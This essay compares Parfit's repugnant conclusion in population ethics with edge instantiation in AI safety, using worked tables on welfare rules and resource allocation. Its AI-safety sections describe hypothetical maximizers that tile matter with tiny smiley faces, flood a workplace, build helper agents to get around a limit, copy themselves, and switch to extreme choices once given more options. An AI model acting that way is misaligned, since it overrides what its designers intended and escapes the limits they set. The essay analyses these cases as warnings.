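# The repugnant conclusion as edge instantiation of total-welfare objectives

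## Total welfare, the repugnant conclusion and edge instantiation

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of beings exist. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named its best-known problem, the repugnant conclusion, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If the better outcome is always the one with more total welfare, then a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety has a similar-looking problem. An agent that searches hard for the highest score on an objective tends to find it in an extreme case that its designers never had in mind. *Edge instantiation* (2016), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes this tendency and explains why it is hard to fix. If the objective is total welfare, a world crammed with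 barely good lives looks like such a case, but it is less clear whether it is one, because Parfit was comparing worlds and Yudkowsky was describing agents that choose.

### Three ways to score a population

Welfare is how good a life is for the being who lives it. A welfare of zero marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. In *Repugnant Conclusion*, Arrhenius (2013) uses "positive welfare" to mean having a life worth living. A population objective, which philosophers call a population axiology, is a rule that scores whole populations, including populations of different sizes. The total rule adds up everyone's welfare. The average rule divides that sum by the number of lives. The critical-level rule subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from the welfare of each life and adds up the results.

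The table applies the three rules to three invented populations, with a critical level of 10.

| Population | Lives (billions) | Welfare per life | Total score (billions) | Average score | Critical-level score (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Z | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 | −18,000 |

The total rule ranks Z first, the average rule ranks A first, and the critical-level rule ranks B first. These rankings differ only because the populations differ in size, since all three rules rank any two populations of the same size the same way.

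Exact figures like these are a convenience. Parfit thought that the welfare of different people can be compared only roughly, and he needed to claim just that some people are worse off than others, by larger or smaller amounts.

### Parfit's conclusion

Parfit begins with a choice that a real country might face between two populations, A and B. B has twice as many people as A, with worse housing, more crowded schools and more pollution, but each life in B is still more than half as much worth living as each life in A. B is therefore better on the total rule, just as two bottles more than half full hold more milk than one full bottle. The same reasoning can be repeated with larger and worse-off populations until it reaches Z, an enormous population whose members' lives are only just worth living. Z can still have the greatest total, just as a heap of bottles with one drop in each might hold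 the most milk.

Parfit carefully limited the scope of the result when he stated it in 1984: "For any possible population of at least ten billion people ..."

To see why the total rule implies this, suppose A contains *n* lives at welfare *h*, so its total is *n* × *h*. For any positive welfare level *e*, however close to zero, a population of *m* lives at that level has a total of *m* × *e*, which is larger than A's when *m* exceeds *n* × *h* / *e*. If A has ten billion lives at 100 and the drab level is 1, any population of more than a trillion drab lives has a larger total. If the drab level is 0.01, it takes more than a hundred trillion. Making the lives in A better only raises the number required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* traces the result to the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which is that any positive number, added to itself enough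 times, exceeds any other number.

A life could be barely worth living because great joys just outweigh great agonies, but Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, asks the reader to imagine lives that are painless and dull, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes". The people in Z never suffer, though it is easy to picture them as miserable. The total rule is therefore not counting suffering as happiness, and any objection to Z has to be about how the rule adds up small amounts of real good.

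Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, describe the conclusion as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal, not just for the total rule, partly because an argument from repeated additions of good lives reaches the same conclusion from weaker premises.

### Edge instantiation

A maximizer is an agent that searches its available options and takes the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky considers someone who has an ordinary outcome in mind, writes a scoring function that seems to reward it, and gives the function to a very capable maximizer. On many kinds of problem, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of solutions. That solution may be a very strange instance of the intended outcome, or no instance of it at all.

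The standard example began with a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He wanted AI systems to promote human happiness, and suggested giving them the goal of making humans smile and training them on pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would end up filling as much of the universe as it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the system has an amount of matter *M* and each face takes an amount *s*, it can make *M* / *s* faces. Only the number of faces counts toward the goal, so the system does best by making each one as small as physics allows.

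The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) made the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables under a system's control, optimization "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of them. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that maximizes human safety and drives human freedom to zero. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that this pattern is likely when a system pushes some variable to a value that would not occur naturally, but finds it less obvious when the variables need only take plausible values. The problem arises from maximizing something that competes with what the objective omits.

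Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, thought the smiley-face story contradicted itself because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, quotes a further reply in which Hibbard predicts that such a system would recognize human expressions better than humans do. That may well be right, and if the system's objective rewarded only human faces, the molecular ones would earn nothing. But a system could distinguish a molecular smiley face from a person and still count it as a smile.

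Yudkowsky argues that the problem is hard to fix because simple repairs lead to other extreme solutions. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, thinking of about four buckets of water, and it floods the whole workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. The owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents, within that limit, and they flood the workplace. The owner then caps the score at 1, which four buckets are enough to earn. An agent that maximizes its expected score will still have copies of itself refill the cauldron over and over if this raises its confidence of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. If the agent instead accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, flooding is still acceptable. The agent could even choose it over other acceptable plans if one step in its search happens to rank plans by something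 else, such as how little disk space the search uses. Yudkowsky concludes that most of the easy solutions fail, not that the problem is insoluble.

The argument has two stated assumptions. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that being skilled at maximizing does not make an agent care about what people really meant. Most possible objectives include no such concern unless someone builds it in. The second is that human values are complex. If everything of value were simple enough to write down in full, the score would already include every drawback, so the highest-scoring outcome would be what people wanted, however odd it looked.

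Much depends on that second assumption when total welfare is the objective. If total welfare is all that matters, Z has no hidden defect, and an agent that brings it about has made no mistake. Some philosophers hold a view close to this. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, cite Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö among those who accept the repugnant conclusion because they think lives of low positive welfare really are valuable. Some defenders add that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, was not persuaded by this, because people who cannot picture many billions of lives can still understand the belief that no number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones. This is a moral dispute that the theory of optimization cannot settle.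 Anyone who calls Z an edge instantiation has already sided with Parfit in assuming that total welfare leaves something out.

### Where the two ideas meet and part

If it does leave something out, the two cases are similar. In Parfit's sequence, the number of lives rises as their quality falls, and in the other story, the number of faces rises as they shrink. In both, someone starts with a picture of what they want, a flourishing population or a happy human face, and the highest score goes to something very different.

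Two 2019 papers on AI objectives have already made the connection. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* lists the repugnant conclusion among the problems that any complete ranking of populations must choose between, and ties it to the objective of maximizing total wellbeing. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* goes further and compares Z to examples of perverse instantiation, Nick Bostrom's broader class of cases in which an agent achieves a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. It argues that the total rule counts only a detached measure of future people's wellbeing and leaves out the repugnance that most people feel at Z. The paper adds that people already living in a world like Z might find a move to A repugnant, since the move could involve extinction or genocide. That point falls outside Parfit's comparison, which holds other things equal. Parfit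 also allows for a history in which only worlds like Z ever occur, with no one driven from one world to the other.

Welfare per life has weight in the total rule, unlike the size of a smiley face in an objective that counts smiles. A system with that objective would accept any amount of shrinkage for one more face. The total rule gives one life at 100 the same weight as a hundred lives at 1. A version of Z with only 500 billion lives would therefore rank below A, because it would total 500 billion units and A totals 1,000 billion. So quality of life is not one of Russell's unconstrained variables, since it falls only where numbers rise enough to make up for the loss.

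The total rule doesn't constrain how a given total is divided among lives. A thousand billion units of welfare get the same score whether they come from ten billion lives at 100 or a thousand billion lives at 1. The rule doesn't inherently favour large populations, and a famous earlier objection to it concerns a single life of extraordinary quality. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a Utility Monster, a being who gains more happiness from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up, so that maximizing total welfare means giving the monster everything. Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine such a life, which would have to be millions of times as much worth living as an ordinary one. He described Z as another Utility Monster, one that people can imagine and whose greater sum comes from the number of lives. The same objective can therefore favour very many poor lives or one superb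 life, depending on how resources turn into welfare, which the objective doesn't specify.

### Ranking worlds and selecting from them

The repugnant conclusion is about which imagined world would be better if it existed, so it does not matter whether anyone could bring Z about. Parfit conceded that A and B could be real alternatives while A and Z could not, but he called a choice between A and Z "merely technically impossible" because it requires different assumptions about resources and no change in the laws of nature. In 1986 he defended the use of such imagined cases with an analogy. Suppose a moral view implies that the painless destruction of all life on Earth would be best, because it would end all suffering. Someone who thinks that outcome terrible cannot save the view by pointing out that nobody is able to destroy all life. This seems correct as an argument about which principle is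 true.

A maximizer chooses the best feasible outcome, so its choice depends on the feasible set (the outcomes that the available resources and technology allow) as well as on the objective. The total rule has no highest score over all imaginable populations, since adding one more life worth living to any population raises the total. An optimum exists only where something limits the total, and which outcome is optimal depends on that limit.

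In the table, the total rule and the critical-level rule both select B if A and B are the only feasible populations, even though they value Z very differently. If Z is also feasible, the total rule selects Z and the critical-level rule still selects B. Yudkowsky warns of something similar in AI systems, which may behave normally while they have few options and then choose an extreme one when more become available.

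Budolfson and Spears make the same distinction between ranking and choosing for climate policy, where political limits leave only a bounded and rather coarse set of options. They argue that under both the total and average rules, the best option is probably to cut carbon emissions as fast as politics allows. Economists call an optimum at the limit of what is feasible a corner solution. The two rules can still differ on how much worse it would be to make only 90 per cent of the cuts, but this does not change the choice.

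Agreement about the best option therefore does not require agreement about the ranking, and a rule that ranks some vast Z above A need not select anything like Z when resources are finite. Parfit noticed one reason in a 1984 endnote. Bringing a life even up to zero welfare takes a large amount of resources, and a world like Z needs that amount for every one of its members.

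## How repeated additions lead to a vast population of barely good lives

Rejecting the total rule is not enough to avoid Z, because Parfit also found an argument that reaches Z through small comparisons between populations, without assuming that a larger total is always better. The argument applies to choices as well as rankings, since an agent that accepts only improvements could make the same moves one at a time.

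### Parfit's three premises

Parfit sets his example in a past century, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In A, people live only in Europe, Asia and Africa, and their lives are very good. A+ has the same people, just as well off, plus an equally large group in the Americas whose lives are well worth living but less good. Neither group knows that the other exists, so the inequality between them involves no injustice. Parfit calls a change like this mere addition, because it adds lives worth living without making anyone else worse off. He thinks most people could not honestly say that it would have been better if the Americans had never existed, and he concludes that A+ is not worse than A.

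Suppose the environment changes so that the Americans gain more than the others lose and everyone ends up equally well off. The same people exist before and after, so ordinary moral judgments apply. Most people would call the change an improvement, since the larger gains go to those who were worse off. The result is B, which has twice as many people as A, all of them worse off than the people in A. If A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, since B is better than A+. But A+ is not worse than A, so B cannot be worse than A either, although most people believe it is.

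The argument needs three premises:

- **Addition:** adding lives worth living, at no cost to anyone else, does not make an outcome worse.
- **Levelling:** bringing the worse off and the better off to the same level is an improvement if the gains exceed the losses.
- **Transitivity:** an outcome that is better than a second outcome is also better than anything the second is better than.

### Eight rounds in numbers

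One round leads only from A to B, and reaching something like Z takes many rounds. In an invented example, the population starts as 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100. Each round adds as many people as already exist, at a tenth of their welfare, and then sets everyone's welfare to 56 per cent of what the existing people had before. Average welfare after the addition is 55 per cent of that earlier level, so the levelling slightly raises total welfare. In the first round, the original people lose 44 each and the newcomers gain 46 each.

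| Round | People | Newcomers' welfare on arrival | Everyone's welfare after levelling | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | – | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 | 56 | 112,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 5.6 | 31.4 | 125,440 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 3.1 | 17.6 | 140,493 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 157,352 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 0.98 | 5.5 | 176,234 |
| 6 | 64,000 | 0.55 | 3.1 | 197,382 |
| 7 | 128,000 | 0.31 | 1.7 | 221,068 |
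| 8 | 256,000 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 247,596 |

Doubling the population while multiplying each person's welfare by 0.56 raises total welfare by 12 per cent each round, so after eight rounds the total is about 2.5 times its starting value. The premises allow the chain to continue, and another eight rounds would take each person's welfare below 0.01. The figures leave out the growing resources each round would need.

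The chain has a gap, because under the addition premise the larger population is only "not worse" than the smaller one. In 2016 Parfit pointed out that when things differ greatly in kind, there may be no precise truth about which is better, and then "not worse than" is not transitive. A career as a fairly successful writer may be no worse than a career as a doctor, which may be no worse than a career as a slightly more successful writer, yet the first writing career is worse than the second. Similarly, each round of additions might produce a population that is not worse than the one before, while the population after the eighth round is still worse than the original.

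Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes this gap by having the addition also benefit the existing people. He calls this benign addition, and it makes A+ better than A. In the chain above, the welfare of the first 1,000 people could rise from 100 to 101 when the newcomers are added at 10. The average would then be 55.5, so levelling everyone at 56 would still bring a net gain. With the same 1 per cent rise in each round, the populations after levelling would match those in the table, and every step would be an improvement.

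Huemer's example uses a single round. It starts with a million people at welfare level 100. They rise to 101 as 99 million others join them at level 1, and then all hundred million move to level 3, which makes total welfare three times what it was at the start.

### Agents that take the path

An agent that accepted each of these improvements would replace 1,000 excellent lives with 256,000 barely good ones without comparing the two populations. It would stop early if any intermediate step were unavailable. A maximizer that uses the total rule would compare the two populations' total welfare directly, 100,000 against 247,596, and choose the larger total even if no population in between were feasible.

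A looser standard would let an agent accept any outcome that is not worse than the present one. If Parfit is right about imprecision, a series of such moves could lead the agent to an outcome worse than the one it started from.

If the changes were actually carried out, anyone among the original 1,000 who lived through all eight rounds would also fall from 100 to less than 1. Parfit considers the complaint that this makes the argument a trick, because the addition looks harmless only until the levelling begins. He replies that even if the world had always been A+ and never changed, we could still ask whether it would have been better without the worse-off group, and whether levelling would have been an improvement. That seems a good answer if the aim is to rank worlds. It is less satisfactory for people living under an agent that makes both changes, since they would have reason to oppose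 the addition if they knew the levelling would follow.

The agent's objective could instead be prioritarian, giving more weight to welfare the worse off its recipient is, for example by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. On that rule the original population scores 10,000. Adding 1,000 people at 10 raises the score to about 13,160, and levelling raises it to about 14,970. After eight rounds it is about 251,800, some 25 times the starting score, so a prioritarian agent has more to gain from the chain than a total-welfare maximizer.

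Huemer takes the argument to suggest the total rule, but the argument doesn't single out that rule, because the square-root rule satisfies the same premises in these cases and disagrees with the total rule elsewhere. For example, the square-root rule ranks 2,000 people at welfare 40 above 1,000 people at welfare 100, although the larger group has less total welfare.

Agents with other objectives stop early in this sequence. One that maximizes average welfare rejects the first addition, which lowers the average from 100 to 55. One that uses a critical level of 10 scores 90,000 at the start, 92,000 after round one and 85,440 after round two, so it stops at 2,000 people.

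### The price of refusing a step

Average, critical-level and most variable-value views reject the addition premise, at least for some additions. Their defenders must accept that an outcome can be worse because it contains extra people who are glad to be alive and whose existence harms no one. Parfit makes this harder to accept by imagining that the worse-off group is deaf and lives among the better off, since few people would claim that it would be better if the deaf people had never existed.

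Some critics object to the addition only because it creates inequality. Parfit answers them with a second argument, set in a future when people have colonized thousands of planets. It compares A+, which has two groups of equal size, with Alpha, in which both groups are better off, at 105, and a huge number of other people live at 45. The gap between rich and poor is slightly wider in Alpha, but the better off are a fraction of one per cent of the population, so Parfit thinks the inequality is no worse overall. Anyone who still prefers A+ must accept that everyone in it would have been better off in Alpha.

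From there, the best-off people repeatedly lose a little while an equally large group gains much more. The whole process then repeats until it reaches Omega 100, where lives are barely worth living. The argument resembles the puzzle in which a heap always remains a heap as grains are removed one at a time. Parfit replies that the puzzle relies on steps that seem to make no difference, whereas each of his steps is supposed to make things better.

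Perfectionism, the view Parfit proposed, objects to the levelling step. It holds that a change can be for the worse, even if it greatly benefits people, when it destroys one of the best things in life. If Mozart's music disappears in the first redistribution and Haydn's in the next, a perfectionist can reject the first. The objection has to come early, while the best things are still at stake, because it would be hard to justify denying great benefits to the worst off to save a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*.

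Parfit admitted that the view sometimes seemed crazy to him, because good things shade into slightly less good ones. He still preferred it to Elitism, on which the best-off people matter most. Huemer objects that letting a few people hear Mozart might then matter more than food, shelter and medical care for millions. Objectives that reward variety among lives give a different reason to reject a larger population, since it may contain less variety.

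Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels instead reject transitivity, so they can agree that every step is an improvement and still hold that Z is worse than A. Huemer replies with a money pump argument, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each trade and ends up with the original option and less money. This assumes that choosing the better option is always rational, which some defenders of intransitivity dispute. An agent that always moves to a better outcome would have a similar problem even without money, because it would keep cycling from A to Z and back to A.

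Huemer finds the same fault in Jan Narveson's view that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Benign addition is better for the original people, and levelling is better on balance for those who exist, but going straight from A to Z benefits nobody who exists in both. Worse, the view implies that creating ten billion people in constant agony would be an improvement if it slightly benefited people who already existed.

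Parfit's later position keeps "better than" transitive. In 2016 he suggested that enough lives of high quality are better than any number of much less good lives, even though each extra good life adds value. This doesn't require a point at which a tiny loss of quality determines which population is better, because there can be a range of cases in which neither is. If every benign addition is an improvement, this view must deny that every levelling is. An agent that accepted only definite improvements would then stop somewhere along the chain, though the view doesn't specify exactly where.

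### The case for accepting the conclusion

Huemer thinks it is easier to give up the intuition against Z than any of the premises, and he suggests several reasons the intuition might be mistaken. People may imagine living in A and in Z and ask which they would prefer, which ignores how many others get to live in Z. They are also bad at compounding small quantities. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if it could be folded in half fifty times, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. And a life at 2 is hard to tell from a life at −1, so a reader who pictures Z may be picturing lives that are not worth living.

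These reasons to distrust a reaction do not show that Z is better, but Huemer has further arguments that it is. In one, a friend advises a couple not to have a third child because it would make them slightly worse off, which sounds reasonable. Twenty years later the daughter, Sally, has a good life, and the friend says it would have been better if she had never been born. This sounds terrible, although it makes the same comparison. Huemer trusts the second reaction and concludes that a new good life can make up for a loss to existing people.

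In another argument, Huemer claims that longer duration can make up for lower intensity, and more people can make up for shorter duration. Ten minutes at a welfare level of 10 are as good as five minutes at 20, and two people having five minutes each at 10 is as good as one person having ten. Doubling a population can then make up for halving its average welfare.

Parfit rejects this kind of trade even within one life. He would prefer a Century of Ecstasy to a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes, and denies that any number of drab days would make the eternity better. Huemer answers similar claims by arguing that one second of ecstasy seems worth less than a thousand years of mild pleasure. This is a fair objection to the view that even the briefest ecstasy outweighs any amount of lesser pleasure, but Parfit needs to claim only that some sufficiently long period of ecstasy does.

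In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) defends the conclusion, as he first did in 2002, with a stepwise argument much like Huemer's. He adds that if the conclusion were repugnant in itself, every example of it should seem repugnant. In his counterexample, A contains ten billion blue whales, each of which feeds contentedly for eighty years and accumulates 1,000 units of happiness. Z contains billions upon billions of ordinary people who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third depressed and a third quite happy, for a total of 1 unit each. In this comparison, it is no longer obvious that A is better.

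The whale example suggests that some of the horror at Z comes from the loss of music, friendship and other higher goods. But it cannot establish the repugnant conclusion, which is a claim about every population of excellent lives. Tännsjö concedes that the conclusion would be false if there were a single A that no Z could surpass.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and others argue for a weaker claim, that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They also agree that the fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory may prove decisive.

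The signatories do not endorse the conclusion, and they disagree about why it should carry less weight. Some distrust the intuition, some read the impossibility theorems of population ethics as arguments for the conclusion, and others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning. Zuber and colleagues also cite a late paper in which Parfit called some of his earlier reasoning a mistake, because a conclusion's implausibility is not enough to justify rejecting strong arguments for it. If that is right, supporting Z counts as evidence against a theory, but other evidence can outweigh it.

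### What people say when asked

Huemer claims that the premises match firm and widely shared intuitions. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested one of them in *Population ethical intuitions*, a series of nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. People in the United States compared 1,000 people at a happiness of 100 with a population that also contained another 1,000 at 10, 50 or 90. A separate group of participants judged unhappy populations with the signs reversed. To set inequality aside, the researchers explained that the two groups of 1,000 would never meet. They told half the participants to answer quickly and half to reflect, and analysed 482 responses on a scale from 1 (strongly for the smaller happy population) to 7 (strongly for the larger).

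Adding people at 10, the first addition in the worked chain, got an average rating of 2.71 from those who answered quickly and 3.39 from those who reflected, both below the neutral 4. The reflective group leaned towards adding people only when they were at 90, with an average rating of 4.48.

When asked in general terms, however, the same participants thought it good for happy people to come into existence even if they were less happy than average (mean 4.85). So they found the addition premise appealing as a principle, but less so when they saw the numbers. This weakens Huemer's claim, but the participants' judgments may not be reliable either. Given a world of 1,000 people at −100, participants who judged unhappy populations tended to favor adding 1,000 more miserable people at −90, apparently because this raised the average.

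Other results are also hard to reconcile. Participants thought a population's existence was good only if at least about 62 per cent of its members were happy, even when happiness and unhappiness were equally intense. Yet in another experiment, participants rated adding one very happy person about as good as adding one very unhappy person was bad. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) wrote that some of the results seemed contradictory and warned that the wording of such questions can easily influence the answers. In The Unjournal's summary of this review and another it had commissioned, Reinstein called the work a strong start that needs follow-up.

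In the experiment closest to the repugnant conclusion, Caviola and colleagues skipped the intermediate steps and asked 461 participants whether 1,000 people at happiness level 100 were better than larger populations at lower levels. Participants favoured 100,000 people at level 90 over the thousand, were roughly indifferent when the level was 70, and preferred the thousand when it was 50. They still preferred the thousand to a billion people at level 50, whose total happiness is 500,000 times as large. Mean ratings for that comparison were 2.91 for quick answers and 3.55 after reflection.

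Mistaking a barely good life for a bad one can hardly explain this preference, since 50 is halfway between neutral and the best happiness imaginable, and the analysis excluded people who misunderstood the zero point. Difficulty with large numbers might still explain it. The researchers expect that people would also prefer the thousand to an enormous population at 1, but they did not test lives that close to zero.

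## What a total-welfare maximizer selects from fixed resources

The participants in those experiments judged populations whose happiness was already specified. An agent that must create a population starts with resources instead, and has to decide how many people to divide them among. Arrhenius and Campbell, in *The problem of optimal population size*, describe two ways to raise total welfare: making people's lives better, and adding people whose lives are worth living. When resources are fixed, using more for one leaves less for the other, and a total-welfare maximizer's choice depends on how resources turn into welfare.

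### Welfare per unit of resource

Suppose an agent divides *R* units of resources equally among *N* identical beings, who produce nothing themselves. Each being gets *c* = *R*/*N* units and has a welfare of *u*(*c*). Total welfare is *N* × *u*(*c*), which equals *R* × *u*(*c*)/*c* because *N* = *R*/*c*. Since *R* is fixed, the agent maximizes total welfare by choosing the share *c* with the highest welfare per unit of resources, *u*(*c*)/*c*.

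Adding one more being contributes welfare of *u*(*c*) but takes *c* units of resources from the others. If *u*′(*c*) is the marginal welfare per unit at that level, the others lose about *c* × *u*′(*c*) in total. A larger population is better if *u*(*c*) exceeds that loss, and a smaller one is better if the loss is greater. At an interior solution the two are equal, so *u*(*c*) = *c* × *u*′(*c*).

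The online essay *Logarithms and total utilitarianism* analyzes a logarithmic welfare function, and readers suggest three others in the comments. The table gives total welfare under each function for 100 units of resources. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount every time resources double.

| Beings | Units each | *u* = √*c* | *u* = ln(1 + *c*) | *u* = *c* − 1 | *u* = ln *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
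| 1 | 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 31.6 | 24.0 | 90 | 23.0 |
| 37 | 2.7 | 60.8 | 48.4 | 63 | 36.8 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 94.9 | 67.2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 316.2 | 95.3 | −900 | −2,303 |

If welfare is the square root of each being's resources, the total is √(*RN*), which grows without limit as the population does. A newcomer always adds twice as much welfare as the others lose. A million beings would have a welfare of 0.01 each and a total of 10,000, so this agent chooses something like Z.

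With ln(1 + *c*), the total again always rises with population, but it never reaches *R*, which is 100 here. A thousand beings already produce more than 95 per cent of that. Going from a thousand to a million adds less than 5 to the total and cuts each being's welfare from about 0.095 to 0.0001. A maximizer would still make that change, much as Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling agent keeps refilling the cauldron for a tiny gain in confidence. Neither function has a best population size, so the agent would stop only at some further limit, such as the smallest share a being can physically use.

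If welfare is *c* − 1, the total is *R* − *N*, so each extra being lowers the total by one unit. The best population is a single being who gets everything, a modest version of Nozick's Utility Monster. The essay's linear example was wrong. It assumed that one unit of resources brings a life exactly to zero welfare and that doubling someone's resources doubles their welfare, and it concluded that ten people and 99 people sharing 100 units would have the same total welfare. Together, those assumptions imply that welfare is always zero. A reader corrected the example by making welfare a tenth of whatever a person has beyond the first unit, which gives the ten people a total of 9 and the 99 people a total of 0.1.

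Under the fourth function, ln *c*, total welfare peaks at an intermediate population. A life on one unit has zero welfare, so one unit is the subsistence level. Each newcomer lowers the others' combined welfare by 1, so adding beings raises total welfare until each one's welfare has fallen to 1. At that point each being has *e* units, about 2.718, and the population is 100/*e*, or about 37.

On any logarithmic welfare function, the best share is *e* times subsistence, or about 2.7 times. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies everyone's welfare by the same number, so the best population stays the same. A reader was therefore right to doubt the essay's claim that the figure *e* came from its choice of logarithm.

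All this assumes equal sharing, but the assumption is harmless. When extra resources help a person less the more they already have, equal shares give any fixed population its highest total. If one person has 2.5 units and another has 7.5, moving both to 5 raises the first person's logarithmic welfare by 0.69 and lowers the second's by 0.41. In the *c* − 1 case, how resources are divided doesn't affect the total.

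### What it costs to be alive

The two logarithmic functions are almost identical for anyone well off. At 50 units, ln(1 + *c*) gives a welfare of 3.93 and ln *c* gives 3.91. Yet the first leads to an unlimited population and the second to 37 beings, because they differ near zero. On ln(1 + *c*), a being with nothing has zero welfare, so any resources at all make its life worth living. On ln *c*, a being needs a whole unit just to reach zero welfare, and the agent must supply that unit for every being it adds.

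A total-welfare maximizer selects barely good lives when staying alive takes almost no resources and each being's first resources add the most welfare. Under these conditions, it can always increase the total by moving resources from existing beings to new ones. If each being needs a fixed amount of resources to survive, adding beings eventually lowers the total, because welfare per unit of resource falls to zero as each being's share approaches that amount.

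Some readers of the essay thought the logarithm avoided the repugnant conclusion because it grows slowly, and that any faster-growing function would bring the conclusion back. One of them offered a counterexample, the cube root of *c* − 1. It eventually grows faster than any logarithm, but its best share is 1.5 units, with a welfare of about 0.79. Another suggested exp(−1/*c*), which is never negative, so no share is small enough to make life bad. But a being with a tenth of a unit has a welfare of less than 0.0001. The best share is one unit, with a welfare of 0.37, and welfare stays below 1 however large the share. Both functions avoid the repugnant conclusion because the first resources do very little good, whatever the reason.

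De la Croix and Doepke (2021), in *A soul's view of the optimal population problem*, find the same division in an economic model with a fixed supply of land. If any positive consumption makes life worth living, total utilitarianism recommends an infinite population whose consumption approaches zero. If life is worth living only above some positive level of consumption, it recommends a finite population whose members have welfare above zero.

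Above zero might still be close to zero, though. One member of their second family of functions is 2(√*c* − 1), on which subsistence is one unit. Replacing the 1 with √*s* makes subsistence *s* units, and the best share is then always four times subsistence. With 100 units to distribute, the results are:

| Subsistence level | Best population | Welfare per life | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
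| 1 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.2 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 250,000 | 0.02 | 5,000 |

In the last row, a being with a whole unit would have a welfare of 1.98, about a hundred times what the agent gives each being. So the most extreme result is impossible if each being needs a fixed amount of resources to exist, but the agent still gets close to it if that amount is small enough. The agent would also gain a great deal by finding ways to keep beings alive with fewer resources, since its total rises a hundredfold between the first row and the last. If it could choose what kind of being to create, it might not choose struggling people. *Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion* predicts that an optimizer would look for the simplest structure that counts as valuable.

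In *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, Nakano and Nishimura (2024) note that as the subsistence level approaches zero, the best consumption level also approaches zero and the best population approaches infinity. They identify this limit with the repugnant conclusion, but very low consumption does not necessarily mean very low welfare. If welfare is the logarithm of *c*/*s*, the best consumption level is still *e* times subsistence and each life still has a welfare of 1, however small subsistence becomes. Those lives do compare less well with the alternatives as subsistence falls, since a being with a whole unit would have a welfare of 4.6 when subsistence is 0.01, and 9.2 when it is 0.0001.

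Maximizing total welfare does not guarantee good lives even when each person needs substantial resources just to exist, either. The economist Partha Dasgupta studies the choice an outside observer would make before anyone exists, which he calls the Genesis Problem. Maskin's *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death* summarizes one of Dasgupta's results. If extra consumption does people little good once their lives are slightly better than neutral, the best population is large and its members' lives are only just good. Raising their consumption further would hardly help them and would mean having far fewer of them.

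Suppose, as an invented example, that subsistence takes one unit of resources, another tenth of a unit brings welfare to 1, and each further point of welfare takes ten units. A life at 100 then needs 991.1 units, which could instead support 901 lives at 1. A total-welfare maximizer chooses the 901 lives. It would not choose lives at 0.01, because each needs almost as many resources as a life at 1. In general, it prefers lives at 1 to a life at 100 only if the life at 100 needs more than a hundred times the resources of a life at 1.

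Strongly diminishing returns can also produce low welfare figures that are less alarming than they seem. If each being's welfare is (1 − 1/*c*⁴)/4, where *c* is its share of resources, total welfare is highest when each being gets about 1.5 units and has a welfare of only 0.2. But welfare cannot exceed 0.25 for these beings, however large their share, so they have four-fifths of the maximum. Calling their lives barely worth living requires some other standard of a good life, perhaps one taken from a different kind of being.

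Much therefore depends on how quickly the benefit of extra resources diminishes, and Maskin doubts two of the usual reasons for assuming that it does. The first, that inequality is bad, is a judgment about how to combine different people's welfare, which the total rule has already settled by adding. The second is that people dislike risk, but someone's attitude to gambles need not match how well their life goes, and the Genesis Problem involves no uncertainty. Maskin allows that welfare might show diminishing returns for other reasons. If it does, that is a fact about how resources affect lives, which economists cannot infer from how people buy insurance.

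*Logarithms and total utilitarianism* cites evidence that self-reported happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, both between countries and within them, and concludes that the repugnant conclusion does not apply in the known universe. This evidence is relevant to diminishing returns, but it does not fix the zero point of welfare. Survey answers from people with comfortable incomes would fit ln *c* and ln(1 + *c*) about equally well, and those two functions lead to opposite choices. The essay also describes the people in its best population as far above subsistence. That seems an overstatement for people with 2.7 times the minimum, since someone with 100 times the minimum would have 4.6 times their welfare.

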